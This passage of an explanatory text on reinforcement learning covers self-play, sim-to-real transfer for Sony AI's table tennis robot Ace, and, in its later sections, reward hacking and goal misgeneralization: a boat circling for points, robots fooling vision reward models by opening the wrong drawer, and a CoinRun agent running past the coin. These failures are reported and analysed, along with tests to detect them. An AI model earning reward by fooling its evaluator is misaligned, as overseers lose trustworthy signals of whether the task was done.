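An agent trained by self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back. Training against a mix of older versions helps, but amateurs have still beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into positions that rarely came up in self-play.

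### OpenAI Five and Gran Turismo Sophy

OpenAI Five showed that self-play could work without search in a much messier game. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map that neither can see in full, and a 45-minute game contains about 20,000 decisions for each player. Rewarding only the final result would have made credit assignment very slow, so OpenAI added rewards during the game. A win earned 5 points and a death lost 1, with small amounts for gold, experience and health. To stop both teams from collecting these rewards without fighting, OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each player's own.

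OpenAI Five played about 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Over ten months, it played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to none.

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, trained for 45,000 hours. The game has realistic car physics, but it ran only on PlayStation consoles and only at normal speed, so Sony AI trained the agent on a small bank of consoles with many cars on each. Sony AI rewarded the agent mainly for progress along the track, with a bonus for overtaking and penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. Sophy's team lost to some of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in July 2021 and won the rematch that October.

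Sophy's task resembled a robot's in some ways. It had to control a heavy car, accounting for momentum and tire grip, and it could not speed up its practice. But it competed in the same simulator it trained in, so what it learned did not have to carry over to a slightly different world.

### Why robots practice in simulation

A table tennis player in a match hits the ball about once a second. At that rate, a million practice shots would take a robot almost 12 days of continuous play, with someone or something feeding it balls. A robot learning by trial and error would also start with bad swings. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, call such training in the real world "prohibitively expensive and unsafe". Their robot, Ace, swings its racket at up to 22 meters per second. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project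 Ace* (2026), the people around it wore helmets, pads and glasses at first, even though it had practiced elsewhere.

A simulator removes most of these problems. It can put the ball back instantly and run many copies of the robot at once. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes a set-up with 1,024 simulated copies for one of its tasks. With 1,024 copies, a million one-second shots would take about 16 minutes, even if each copy ran no faster than real time.

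A robot can learn by practising on the real machine. Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, mention an earlier robot whose makers used real practice wherever they could and simulation only for the rest. For most fast robots, though, engineers prefer to train the policy in simulation and then run it on the machine, which they call sim-to-real transfer. But a policy can learn to rely on anything in the simulator, including the simulator's mistakes.

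One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate by measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulated one to match. Domain randomization starts from the assumption that some error will remain. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new set of physical constants $\xi$, such as friction, mass, motor delay and sensor noise, from ranges that the engineers have chosen. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that give a high average return over all these versions of the world:

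$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\,G \mid \pi_\theta, \xi\,]\,\big]$$

If the real constants lie inside the ranges, the real world is one more variation of what the policy was trained on. Training across the ranges sacrifices some performance. A walking policy that has to handle both ice and carpet may take short, careful steps on each, unless it has a memory and can identify the surface from its last few steps. Randomization also cannot cover an effect that the simulator leaves out.

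Simulation also provides the exact state of the simulated world. A real robot tracks a ball through cameras, with noise and delay, and may not yet have an estimate of its spin. A policy that used the simulator's exact spin value would fail on the real robot, which doesn't have it. The critic can use that value safely because, like the tokamak controller's critic, it is a value network that runs only during training.

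Suppose two incoming balls look identical in the policy's camera data, but one has heavy backspin and is much harder to return. A critic with only that data would predict the same result for both. A good swing at the hard ball might then score below the prediction, and training would discourage it. A critic that is also given the spin predicts a worse result for the hard ball, so its assessment reflects the quality of the swing. Sony AI used a "privileged critic" of this kind for both Sophy and Ace. Peter Dürr, who led the Ace project, says he doubted it would work on a physical robot until he saw the results. The policy had learned to combine its imperfect measurements and anticipate the ball's path without explicit instructions.

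### Why policies output joint positions

A robot's joints move because motors apply torque, so it might seem natural for the policy to choose the torques. Many policies instead choose a target angle for each joint and leave the torque to a conventional controller. Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains the usual arrangement in a talk on getting policies to work on real machines. The controller computes

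$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ is the joint's angle and $\dot{q}$ is its speed. It acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, with some damping to stop it from swinging back and forth. $K_p$ is the stiffness of the spring and $K_d$ the strength of the damping. The target is a resting pose plus the policy's output, multiplied by a scaling factor.

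This helps because the controller runs much faster than the policy. A policy typically produces a new action about 50 times a second, while the controller may update its torque thousands or tens of thousands of times a second. If the policy chose a torque directly, the motor would keep applying it for 20 milliseconds, even if the joint had already gone too far. With a target position, the controller reduces the torque as the joint approaches the target. The controller also reduces the effect of small errors in the simulator, such as friction that the simulator left out.

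The stiffness of the spring affects how well the policy learns. Morgenstein's rule of thumb is to divide the motor's torque limit by the joint's range of motion to get $K_p$, and to divide that by 20 to get $K_d$. For a joint with a limit of 60 newton-meters and a range of 3 radians, $K_p$ is 20 and $K_d$ is 1. If the policy outputs a target position 0.5 radians away, the spring pulls with 10 newton-meters. If the target is 1 radian away, it pulls with 20. The two actions have different results, so training can compare them.

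With a $K_p$ of 200, any target more than 0.3 radians away would call for more than the motor's maximum of 60 newton-meters. The motor would give the same torque for any two such targets, so the policy would learn nothing from trying one instead of the other. Engineers used to conventional control tend to choose stiff springs because they follow a target accurately, but according to Morgenstein this often produces jerky policies that never settle down. His advice comes mainly from walking robots. Ace's controllers are stiff, and its engineers dealt with the consequences differently.

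### How Ace plays table tennis

Ace, a table tennis robot, is an arm with six rotating joints on a base that slides in two directions. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) consider these eight movements the minimum for competitive play: three to position the racket, two to tilt it and three to control the speed and direction of the shot. "There's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis," Dürr told Fortune (*Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026).

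Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, and three further camera systems measure its spin. In the version that Bi and colleagues describe, a separate network takes the last 12 measurements, which cover about 60 milliseconds, and predicts the ball's position, speed and spin over the next 300 milliseconds. The policy receives some of these predictions, the robot's state, and a skill to carry out, such as topspin to the left. Ace takes about 20 milliseconds to move after seeing the ball, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player.

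The action is a set of target positions, which the control computer sends to the motor controllers every millisecond. Robohub's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that Ace recalculates its path every few tens of milliseconds, so each calculation would supply a series of targets.

The controllers follow these targets closely, with a delay of less than 6 milliseconds, but at full speed that leaves the racket almost 13 centimeters behind its target. Mukai and colleagues measured how each joint responds to commands and built that response, including the delay, into the simulator so that the policy could learn to aim ahead. Their models of the joints predict the racket's position to within about half a millimeter of its measured position on average. But that measurement comes from sensors in the motors, which cannot detect bending further along the arm. Conti and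 colleagues estimate that bending, calibration errors and manufacturing tolerances can add errors of around 8 millimeters.

Ace's basic reward is for returning the ball with the skill it was asked to use. Other racket-sport robots show what such a reward can look like in detail. The muscle-driven robot mentioned above has a target in the middle of the opponent's side, and its reward depends on where the ball lands. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) lists a reward with more than a dozen terms. Hitting the ball has a weight of 200, where it lands 30, and approaching it 10, and there are penalties for the robot colliding with itself, overloading its wrist and moving jerkily. The weights multiply quantities of very different sizes, so the term with the largest weight doesn't necessarily have the most influence. Game designers rarely need such a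 list, since smooth movement doesn't matter in a game like chess.

Ace learned entirely in simulation, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic that trains a policy and a critic together while encouraging varied actions. Each episode began when a simulated ball arrived and ended when the robot hit or missed it. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, the simulated balls started from situations in recorded human play. Because the robot's build is symmetrical, the engineers could also double the data by mirroring every shot.

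It is unclear how much Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, owes to self-play. The company's president, Michael Spranger, has said that the robot "plays against itself to improve", and Robohub also mentions self-play. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) reports that earlier table tennis robots improved by competing against past versions of their own policies. But Bi and colleagues write that their policy trained entirely on single shots, so it had no opponent to play. In that version, at least, recordings of people took the place of the copies of itself that AlphaZero plays against. Short episodes make credit assignment easy, since the reward comes within a second or so. But they give the policy no practice in setting up a winner two strokes later, and Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, says there is still room for improvement in tactics and strategy.

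### From the simulated table to the real one

An inaccurate simulator is a particular problem in a competitive sport, because a skilled opponent will look for the shots that the robot handles badly and keep playing them. One of Ace's errors was in air resistance. A standard model of ball flight gives the drag force as

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_D\,\rho A v^2$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ is the ball's cross-section and $v$ is its speed. Older models treated the drag coefficient $C_D$ as a constant. Conti and colleagues found that it is about 0.55 for a slow ball but only 0.47 for a fast one with little spin. For a ball that weighs 2.7 grams and starts at 20 meters per second, this difference moves the predicted position by about 6 centimeters after 0.15 seconds. The largest circle that fits on a racket has a radius of 7 centimeters, so an error of that size could turn a clean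 hit into a mishit. The team discovered the problem only when Ace began to face harder smashes, which stayed in the air longer than the simulator predicted.

Conti and colleagues used data from 277 games to build a new set of models. They made drag depend on speed and spin, and used a small neural network to correct the physics of the ball hitting the racket. The correction fades out for shots unlike those in the network's data, leaving only the ordinary equations. The median distance between where Ace's simulated and real shots landed fell from 37 centimeters with a widely used older set of models to 15 centimeters with the new ones, which was accurate enough for Ace to aim at parts of the table. A quarter of the shots were still off by more than 25 centimeters. Most of the remaining error comes from contact with the racket, especially near its edge or the raised logo on the rubber.

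Bi and colleagues improved transfer by changing the policy's input and leaving its weights alone. During training, the policy received predictions of the ball's flight from the simulator's equations. Afterwards, they replaced these with predictions from a network that had learned from about 100,000 real trajectories. They then replayed 200 recorded shots by professionals, and the policy returned 81 with the old predictor and 117 with the new one. For university players' shots, the number rose from 80 to 146. The gain would probably be smaller with Conti and colleagues' more accurate simulator, because Bi and colleagues trained this policy with fixed values for drag and bounce.

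### Ace's matches against people

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who had trained for more than ten years and practiced 20 hours a week on average, and two professionals from the Japanese league. It won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals, though it won one game against one of them, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that it returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second. It also reacted quickly when a ball clipped the net, an event that is hard to simulate well.

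Ace first beat a professional that December. Between February and April 2026, it played eight professionals with a current or recent world ranking and beat seven of them at least once. They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's rankings, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. Sony AI reports these results in *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Mukai and colleagues count eight wins against nine players, perhaps because Sony AI's results list one player, Shiomi, twice.

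Five of the nine entries on that list were internal tests without external umpires. In the other four, Ace won every match against Kihara and Hirano, half against Igarashi and a third against Ryuzaki. Ono, the only player it never beat, had the lowest career-best ranking of the eight. Hirano thought Ace could be among the top ten women but only about 50th among the men, whose stronger serves and greater power might break through its defense.

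Sony AI had changed a great deal in the meantime, mostly by retraining:

- **Practice shots:** The simulated balls now included shots from the April 2025 matches and from later tests against professionals.
- **Anticipation:** The engineers added a reward for moving into position early.
- **Physics:** New data from competitive play improved the models of flight, table bounce and racket contact.
- **Motors:** The first two joints received stronger motors. In one recorded set of movements, the second joint's old motor had only 6% of its torque to spare at the tightest moment. The team's calculations gave the larger one more than half.
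- **Network size:** The policy roughly doubled to about 4.5 million weights. The critic grew about eightfold to 51.5 million.

The reward for anticipation deals with the shorter time that professionals leave for a reply. Sony AI describes it in words, which amount roughly to

$$r \propto D \times \frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x}$$

where $D$ is the robot's dexterity when it hits the ball, $\Delta t$ is the time between the ball's bounce and the hit, and $\Delta x$ is how far the base moves in that time. (The real formula must have some way to avoid dividing by zero.) A robot earns more if its base is already in place when the ball bounces and it then takes its time over the shot. Dürr had complained that Ace tended to hit the ball too soon after the bounce, a habit that emerged in training without anyone asking for it, and this reward pushes against it. Hirano's account of the new version fits.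 She noticed that Ace moves quickly, stops and only then hits, which made its shots hard for her to read. The reward doesn't have the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged, so the engineers had to rely on testing to see whether it helped.

Sony AI also reduced the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds and found a better way to choose serves. Ace's serves come from a separate program, which searches for good ones in simulation without reinforcement learning, and the team then tests them on the robot. Many serves used to fail on the robot because the simulator always tossed the ball the same way. Varying the simulated toss, much as in domain randomization, greatly reduced these failures. Sony AI made so many changes at once that no one can tell from the match results how much each contributed, though it reports that the larger network earned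 substantially more reward in training.

Ace also has to avoid being predictable. The 2025 version switched between several networks to vary its play. The 2026 version uses one network with nine skills, each combining a direction (left, middle or right) with a kind of spin (backspin, topspin or little spin). For each shot, the system samples a skill and passes it to the policy. An opponent who has seen a hundred of Ace's replies to the same serve still doesn't know where the next one will go. Sampling does not hide a weakness that all nine skills share, such as trouble with a very fast ball to one corner.

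The matches provide little evidence of how long such a weakness would stay hidden, because Sony AI chose opponents who had never played Ace before. Shiomi did face Ace again, and Ace won 75% of their matches in February and all of them three weeks later, but one player's results are limited evidence. Mukai and colleagues think that more match data and retraining might let the current hardware beat the world's best male player, and they consider top players' adaptability the main obstacle.

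### Imitation first, reward afterwards

Ace does one thing. Companies that want a robot to fold laundry in the morning and load a dishwasher in the afternoon usually begin with imitation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the most common way of collecting examples. A person moves the robot through a task by remote control while it records its camera images and joint positions. A network then learns to predict what the robot did next. In the notation of the previous section, training increases

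$$\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

over all the recorded actions $a_i$. This is the same quantity that a policy gradient adjusts, except that every demonstrated action counts equally and there is no return to weight it by.

Training a robot to copy people before training it by reward solves the exploration problem, because the robot may already succeed in half its attempts to fold a shirt. Reward can then reinforce whatever the successful attempts had in common.

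Imitation alone usually leaves the robot unreliable. If a copied policy makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, it gets through 100 steps without one only 37% of the time, and after a mistake it may be in a situation that no demonstrator encountered. People can take over at such moments and add their corrections to the data, but someone has to do this for every new task. Demonstrations are also expensive because each needs a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

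Imitation and reward can also be combined from the start of training. Morgenstein describes humanoid robots that learned from reward alone and walk with small, hesitant steps, because the largest penalty was for falling over. Others were also given recordings of human movement to imitate, and they walk and dance far more smoothly.

Roboticists broadly agree that training by reward should follow imitation, but disagree about where to do it. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to repeat the history of language models, which first imitated text and now use most of their training computation for reinforcement learning. He notes that GPT-6 Astra, whose training included recordings of people and of remote-controlled robots, can already operate robots in basic tasks without further training. He is confident that the winning approach to the reward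 stage will be to copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, train there and then return to the real robot. Amin and colleagues, who built π∗0.6, instead train by reward on real robots.

Ace is strong evidence that simulation can take a policy to a professional level, but table tennis is a favorable case. Its engineers had to model only one kind of ball, one table and one racket, and they still needed measurements from hundreds of games. Their racket model applies only to that combination of blade, rubber and ball. A laundry robot would need simulated towels, shirts and socks turned halfway inside out, and cloth is much harder to simulate than a hard ball. Practice on real laundry gets the physics right automatically, but attempts are slow, and people have to judge the results and crumple the shirts again. Simulation therefore seems better for walking and handling rigid objects,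 while real practice seems better for cloth, food and liquids until simulators improve.

The table compares board and video games with physical robots.

| | Games | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator accuracy | Exact, because the agent trains in the game it will play | Approximate; half of Ace's simulated shots land more than 15 cm from the real ones |
| Resets | Instant, to any position | Instant in simulation; on the machine, a person or device restores the scene |
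| Cost of failure | Some computing time | The same in simulation; on the machine, lost time, damage or injury |
| Source of reward | The result or score, sometimes with added bonuses | Formulas that engineers write for the simulator; on the machine, sensors or human judgment |
| What is frozen in use | The network's weights; AlphaZero's search still runs | The policy's weights; the joint controllers still react, and engineers can replace parts such as Ace's ball predictor |

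## Behaviour that reward teaches by mistake

An agent can score well in training and still have learned to do the wrong thing. In reward hacking, the reward is badly specified, and the agent earns it by doing something the designers didn't want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Engineers have to look for the two problems in different ways, and either can go unnoticed when they freeze the policy and deploy it.

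### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking, which occurred in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

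DeepMind (2020) classes the reward for the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best, the same mistake that made the bicycle circle. The agent had learned well, and further training on the same score would only have made it better at circling.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Call the reward used in training the proxy, and the reward that captures what the designers want the true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

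$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all.

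The proviso matters because the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen always earns 0.9 from the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, across all policies that can choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

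By this standard almost every reward in use is hackable, so the definition is of limited use to an engineer. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold by comparing policies with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The lagoon boat's reward is hackable by this definition if human play is the base policy, since people finish the race.

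### Success detectors that can be fooled

A robot folding real laundry has no score counter. People can label each attempt, as they do for π∗0.6, but that is slow. Many groups now use a reward model, a network that takes the instruction and a video of the attempt and outputs a score.

The policy can learn to fool such a network. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task collected more and more reward from a vision model without ever completing the task. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, found the same pattern when they trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, nearly all simulated, with a reward model as the only source of reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the failures were reward hacking, in which the judge gave high progress scores when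 there was little progress. Newer general models may judge better. With the team's own specialized model, the robots reached 50% on 24 tasks, and failures came more often from rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. When the team trained this model only on expert videos, hacking increased because the model gave too much credit to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

A stricter threshold helps with some errors. In *VLAW* (2026), the judge too often answered "yes" when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. Accepting a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives, but the threshold doesn't prevent mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

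Better reward models train better robots. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested this on a real arm. Before training by reward, the arm put a toy monkey on a towel in 5% of attempts. Training raised that to 75% with human labels, 50% with their model RoboReward 8B and 10% with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On a drawer-opening task, success rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45% respectively. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the trained policy's performance.

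A policy can learn to act on the wrong object while passing two simple checks: the reward model tells successes from failures, and the success rate rises in training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of three, with the upper drawer already partly open. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14%. Training against Robometer, a reward model for robots, raised success by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

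### How a wrong drawer earns reward

Robometer scored attempts that opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, almost as highly as successes. These failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Most failures never got far with any drawer and averaged about 0.18.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard model of training that rewards high scores and penalizes straying from the initial policy. Under this model, the best policy makes an attempt $\tau$ with probability

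$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $r(\tau)$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt got exactly the average score for its kind and $\beta$ were 0.5. The three kinds would then have weights of about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Multiplying these by the starting shares of 17%, 14% and 69%, and rescaling to 100%, gives 30% successes, 23% wrong drawers and 47% other failures. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25% for the first two. Successes outscore wrong drawers throughout, yet both become more common, at the expense of attempts that got nowhere.

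The reward model looked accurate overall because most failures were useless attempts, which were easy to recognize. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, that figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

This shows that success is too narrow a measure. It doesn't overturn Lee and colleagues' correlation, which concerned success, and success did rise. When Luo and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' model, it had the same weakness, giving successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95. Lee and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of error by pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions that didn't match. Luo and colleagues think reward models also need examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

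Their analysis also gives engineers a test to run before training. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes and score each attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The test takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine cases, seven of them made in advance. In one case, a cube-stacking task, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement that the test had flagged and fell to zero in two others. The main limitation is that engineers have to think of a wrong outcome before they can label it.

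In simulation there is also a repair. After each attempt, the engineers put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, render the images again and score those. A robot that opened the upper drawer then gets no credit for it. Luo and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on a real arm, 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Reward used in training | Succeeded | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
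|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The margins of error on the differences are wide, at around 10 points, but the fault clearly carried over from simulation to the real robot. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The Robometer policy succeeds more often than the initial one, so it doesn't meet the definition in *Correlated Proxies* unless the true reward also penalizes opening the wrong drawer.

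### The coin at the end of the level

Correcting the reward is not always enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted the agent to do. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated training levels, but it could be anywhere in the test levels.

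The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value network had learned something different, since its estimate peaked just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was there.

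The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the original fault recurred, but spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to prevent it.

Later work has continued to find the fault, but the 2% figure does not hold in general. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In one game, about 1% of training levels had to separate the intended goal from the wrong one. In the other two, around 10% did.

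Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can learn a similar shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) discusses evidence that vision-language-action models often act on what a scene looks like and make little use of the instruction when the scene alone predicts what to do. This is only an analogy to CoinRun, because the shortcut can come from demonstrations without any training by reward. Robometer, a reward model, had a related fault. When the instruction named the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Reward models are trained networks too, so they can also learn shortcuts, which lead them to give the robot the wrong reward.

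### Why a good test score can hide the wrong goal

Engineers usually test an agent on new levels of the same kind as the training levels. In CoinRun, the new levels have different obstacles but the coin is still at the right, so an agent that seeks the end of the level does as well as one that seeks the coin.

A few levels that separate the two goals may not help if the engineers look only at the average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of levels separates the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha$ is 1%, it can fail every such level and still come within 0.01 of the best possible average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training stops within some margin of the best average return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than that margin, the resulting agent may have the wrong goal.

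The remedy is to build tests that separate things that always appeared together in training. The results also need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a normally trained agent in *CoinRun* got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved. This is little evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 56%.

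Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, including ones that no agent had seen. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the preferred one in 90% of held-out pairs. Agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Engineers could map a small agent's preferences this way before deployment, but a household robot would meet far too many objects for anyone to test them all.

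Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead search for revealing levels automatically. They measure regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets, and train more on levels where it is high. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. In that game, their regret-based methods worked with 1% separating levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But the methods need a good estimate of the best possible return. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level, and in the game with chests it did worse than ordinary training because the agent had rarely played those levels well. The methods also need the reward to be correct on the unusual levels.

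### What freezing does to a learned fault

Freezing a policy keeps its faults along with its skills, which is useful to investigators. Luo and colleagues could run each trained policy 40 times on the real arm and treat the trials as evidence about the same policy, because its weights did not change. When a policy chooses at random, engineers can still reproduce how often a fault occurs, and if they also fix the random numbers and the scene, they can often reproduce the individual mistake.

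Freezing also stops training from making the fault worse. Wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as Robometer training moved the policy further from its starting point. In some runs with a simpler kind of policy, stronger optimization eventually caused wrong-drawer attempts to replace successes. Freezing a policy early limits the fault, but usually leaves the policy less skilled.

Freezing an agent's parameters holds its tendencies constant, but it can still fail more often when its environment changes. A frozen CoinRun agent makes few mistakes while the coins are at the right end of the level, and many more once someone moves them.

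Copying a policy to many robots multiplies its failures. If a company installed the Robometer-trained policy in 1,000 robots that each tried to open 50 drawers a day, they would open about 12,000 wrong drawers daily at the rate measured on the real arm. The robots would also tend to fail together, because any scene that misleads one misleads the rest. Training a separate policy for each robot might not help much, since all five of Luo and colleagues' main training runs against Robometer developed the same fault. With identical copies, though, a fault found in one robot is known to be in all of them, and the same repaired policy can replace every copy.

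### Whether further learning would correct it

An agent that kept learning after deployment could in principle unlearn the fault. This seems reasonably likely to work for goal misgeneralization if the deployment reward is sound. A CoinRun agent receiving the true reward would earn nothing for running past a moved coin. The extra 2% of levels provided the same signal in training.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of this without the true reward. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, and a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, produced two guesses about what had been rewarded, reaching the right-hand end or reaching the coin. A person picked the coin, and the agent trained on that guess in the new levels. It then got the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 59% for the frozen agent. An agent that pursued both guesses, without a person choosing between them,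 got it in 65%. The company was testing its own product on one game, but the result fits the idea that a small amount of correct information matters a lot. If the person had picked the wrong guess, the extra training would have strengthened the agent's habit of running right.

Agents can also keep favouring old goals when the reward is sound. Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages of 3 million steps, with a different goal object in each. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the second object's new features, much as a rat that already expects food from a light learns nothing about a sound played with it. An agent might therefore be slow to learn about the coin if most coins still lay at the right. Both stages took place in training, so this is indirect evidence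 about deployed agents.

Whether further learning corrects reward hacking depends on whether the reward changes. A boat that kept learning from the CoastRunners score would keep circling, and a robot that kept learning from Robometer would probably open more wrong drawers. Deployment can also remove the best protections. In a real kitchen, no simulator records which drawer opened, and nobody can reset the other drawers and render the scene again, so the remaining protections are mostly cameras and people.

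People can correct the detector as well as the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes HIL-SERL, a system whose success detector is given new examples to fix its errors. The survey warns that a detector's accuracy on old records doesn't guarantee reliability once training leads the policy into new situations. Schroeder and colleagues want outside monitoring on any physical robot that learns from such rewards. If the detector's scores rise while the success rate in a sample checked by people stays flat, the robot is triggering the detector without doing the task. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, both measures would have risen, so the people checking would also need to record which drawer the robot had opened.

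## What a frozen policy can still change

A frozen policy can act differently on Friday than it did on Monday. Engineers need an exact definition of freezing to decide whether that counts as a change in the policy.

Each step of a policy is a calculation:

$$(a_t, h_{t+1}) = f_\theta(o_t, h_t, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ is the action. The internal state $h_t$ is everything the agent carries over from earlier steps, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for any random numbers it draws. A policy is frozen if its parameters $\theta$ stay the same throughout deployment ($\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$). The same observation, internal state and random numbers then always give the same action, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Regulators define a "locked" system by a similar condition.

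The definition covers the policy's choices but not their results. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that a frozen OpenAI policy for turning a block in a robot hand averaged about 19 successful turns per trial, but only 4 when the team ran it again later. The equipment had presumably changed.

### Random choices and searches

The frozen Q-learning agent in the corridor goes right at A in 90% of attempts, so two runs can differ at the first step. Unless engineers fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, they can only look for a change by comparing how often each outcome occurs, which takes a lot of data. If a fault occurs in 10% of attempts, a batch of 40 attempts will typically contain between two and six faults, so a rise from two faults in one batch to six in the next is little evidence of a change.

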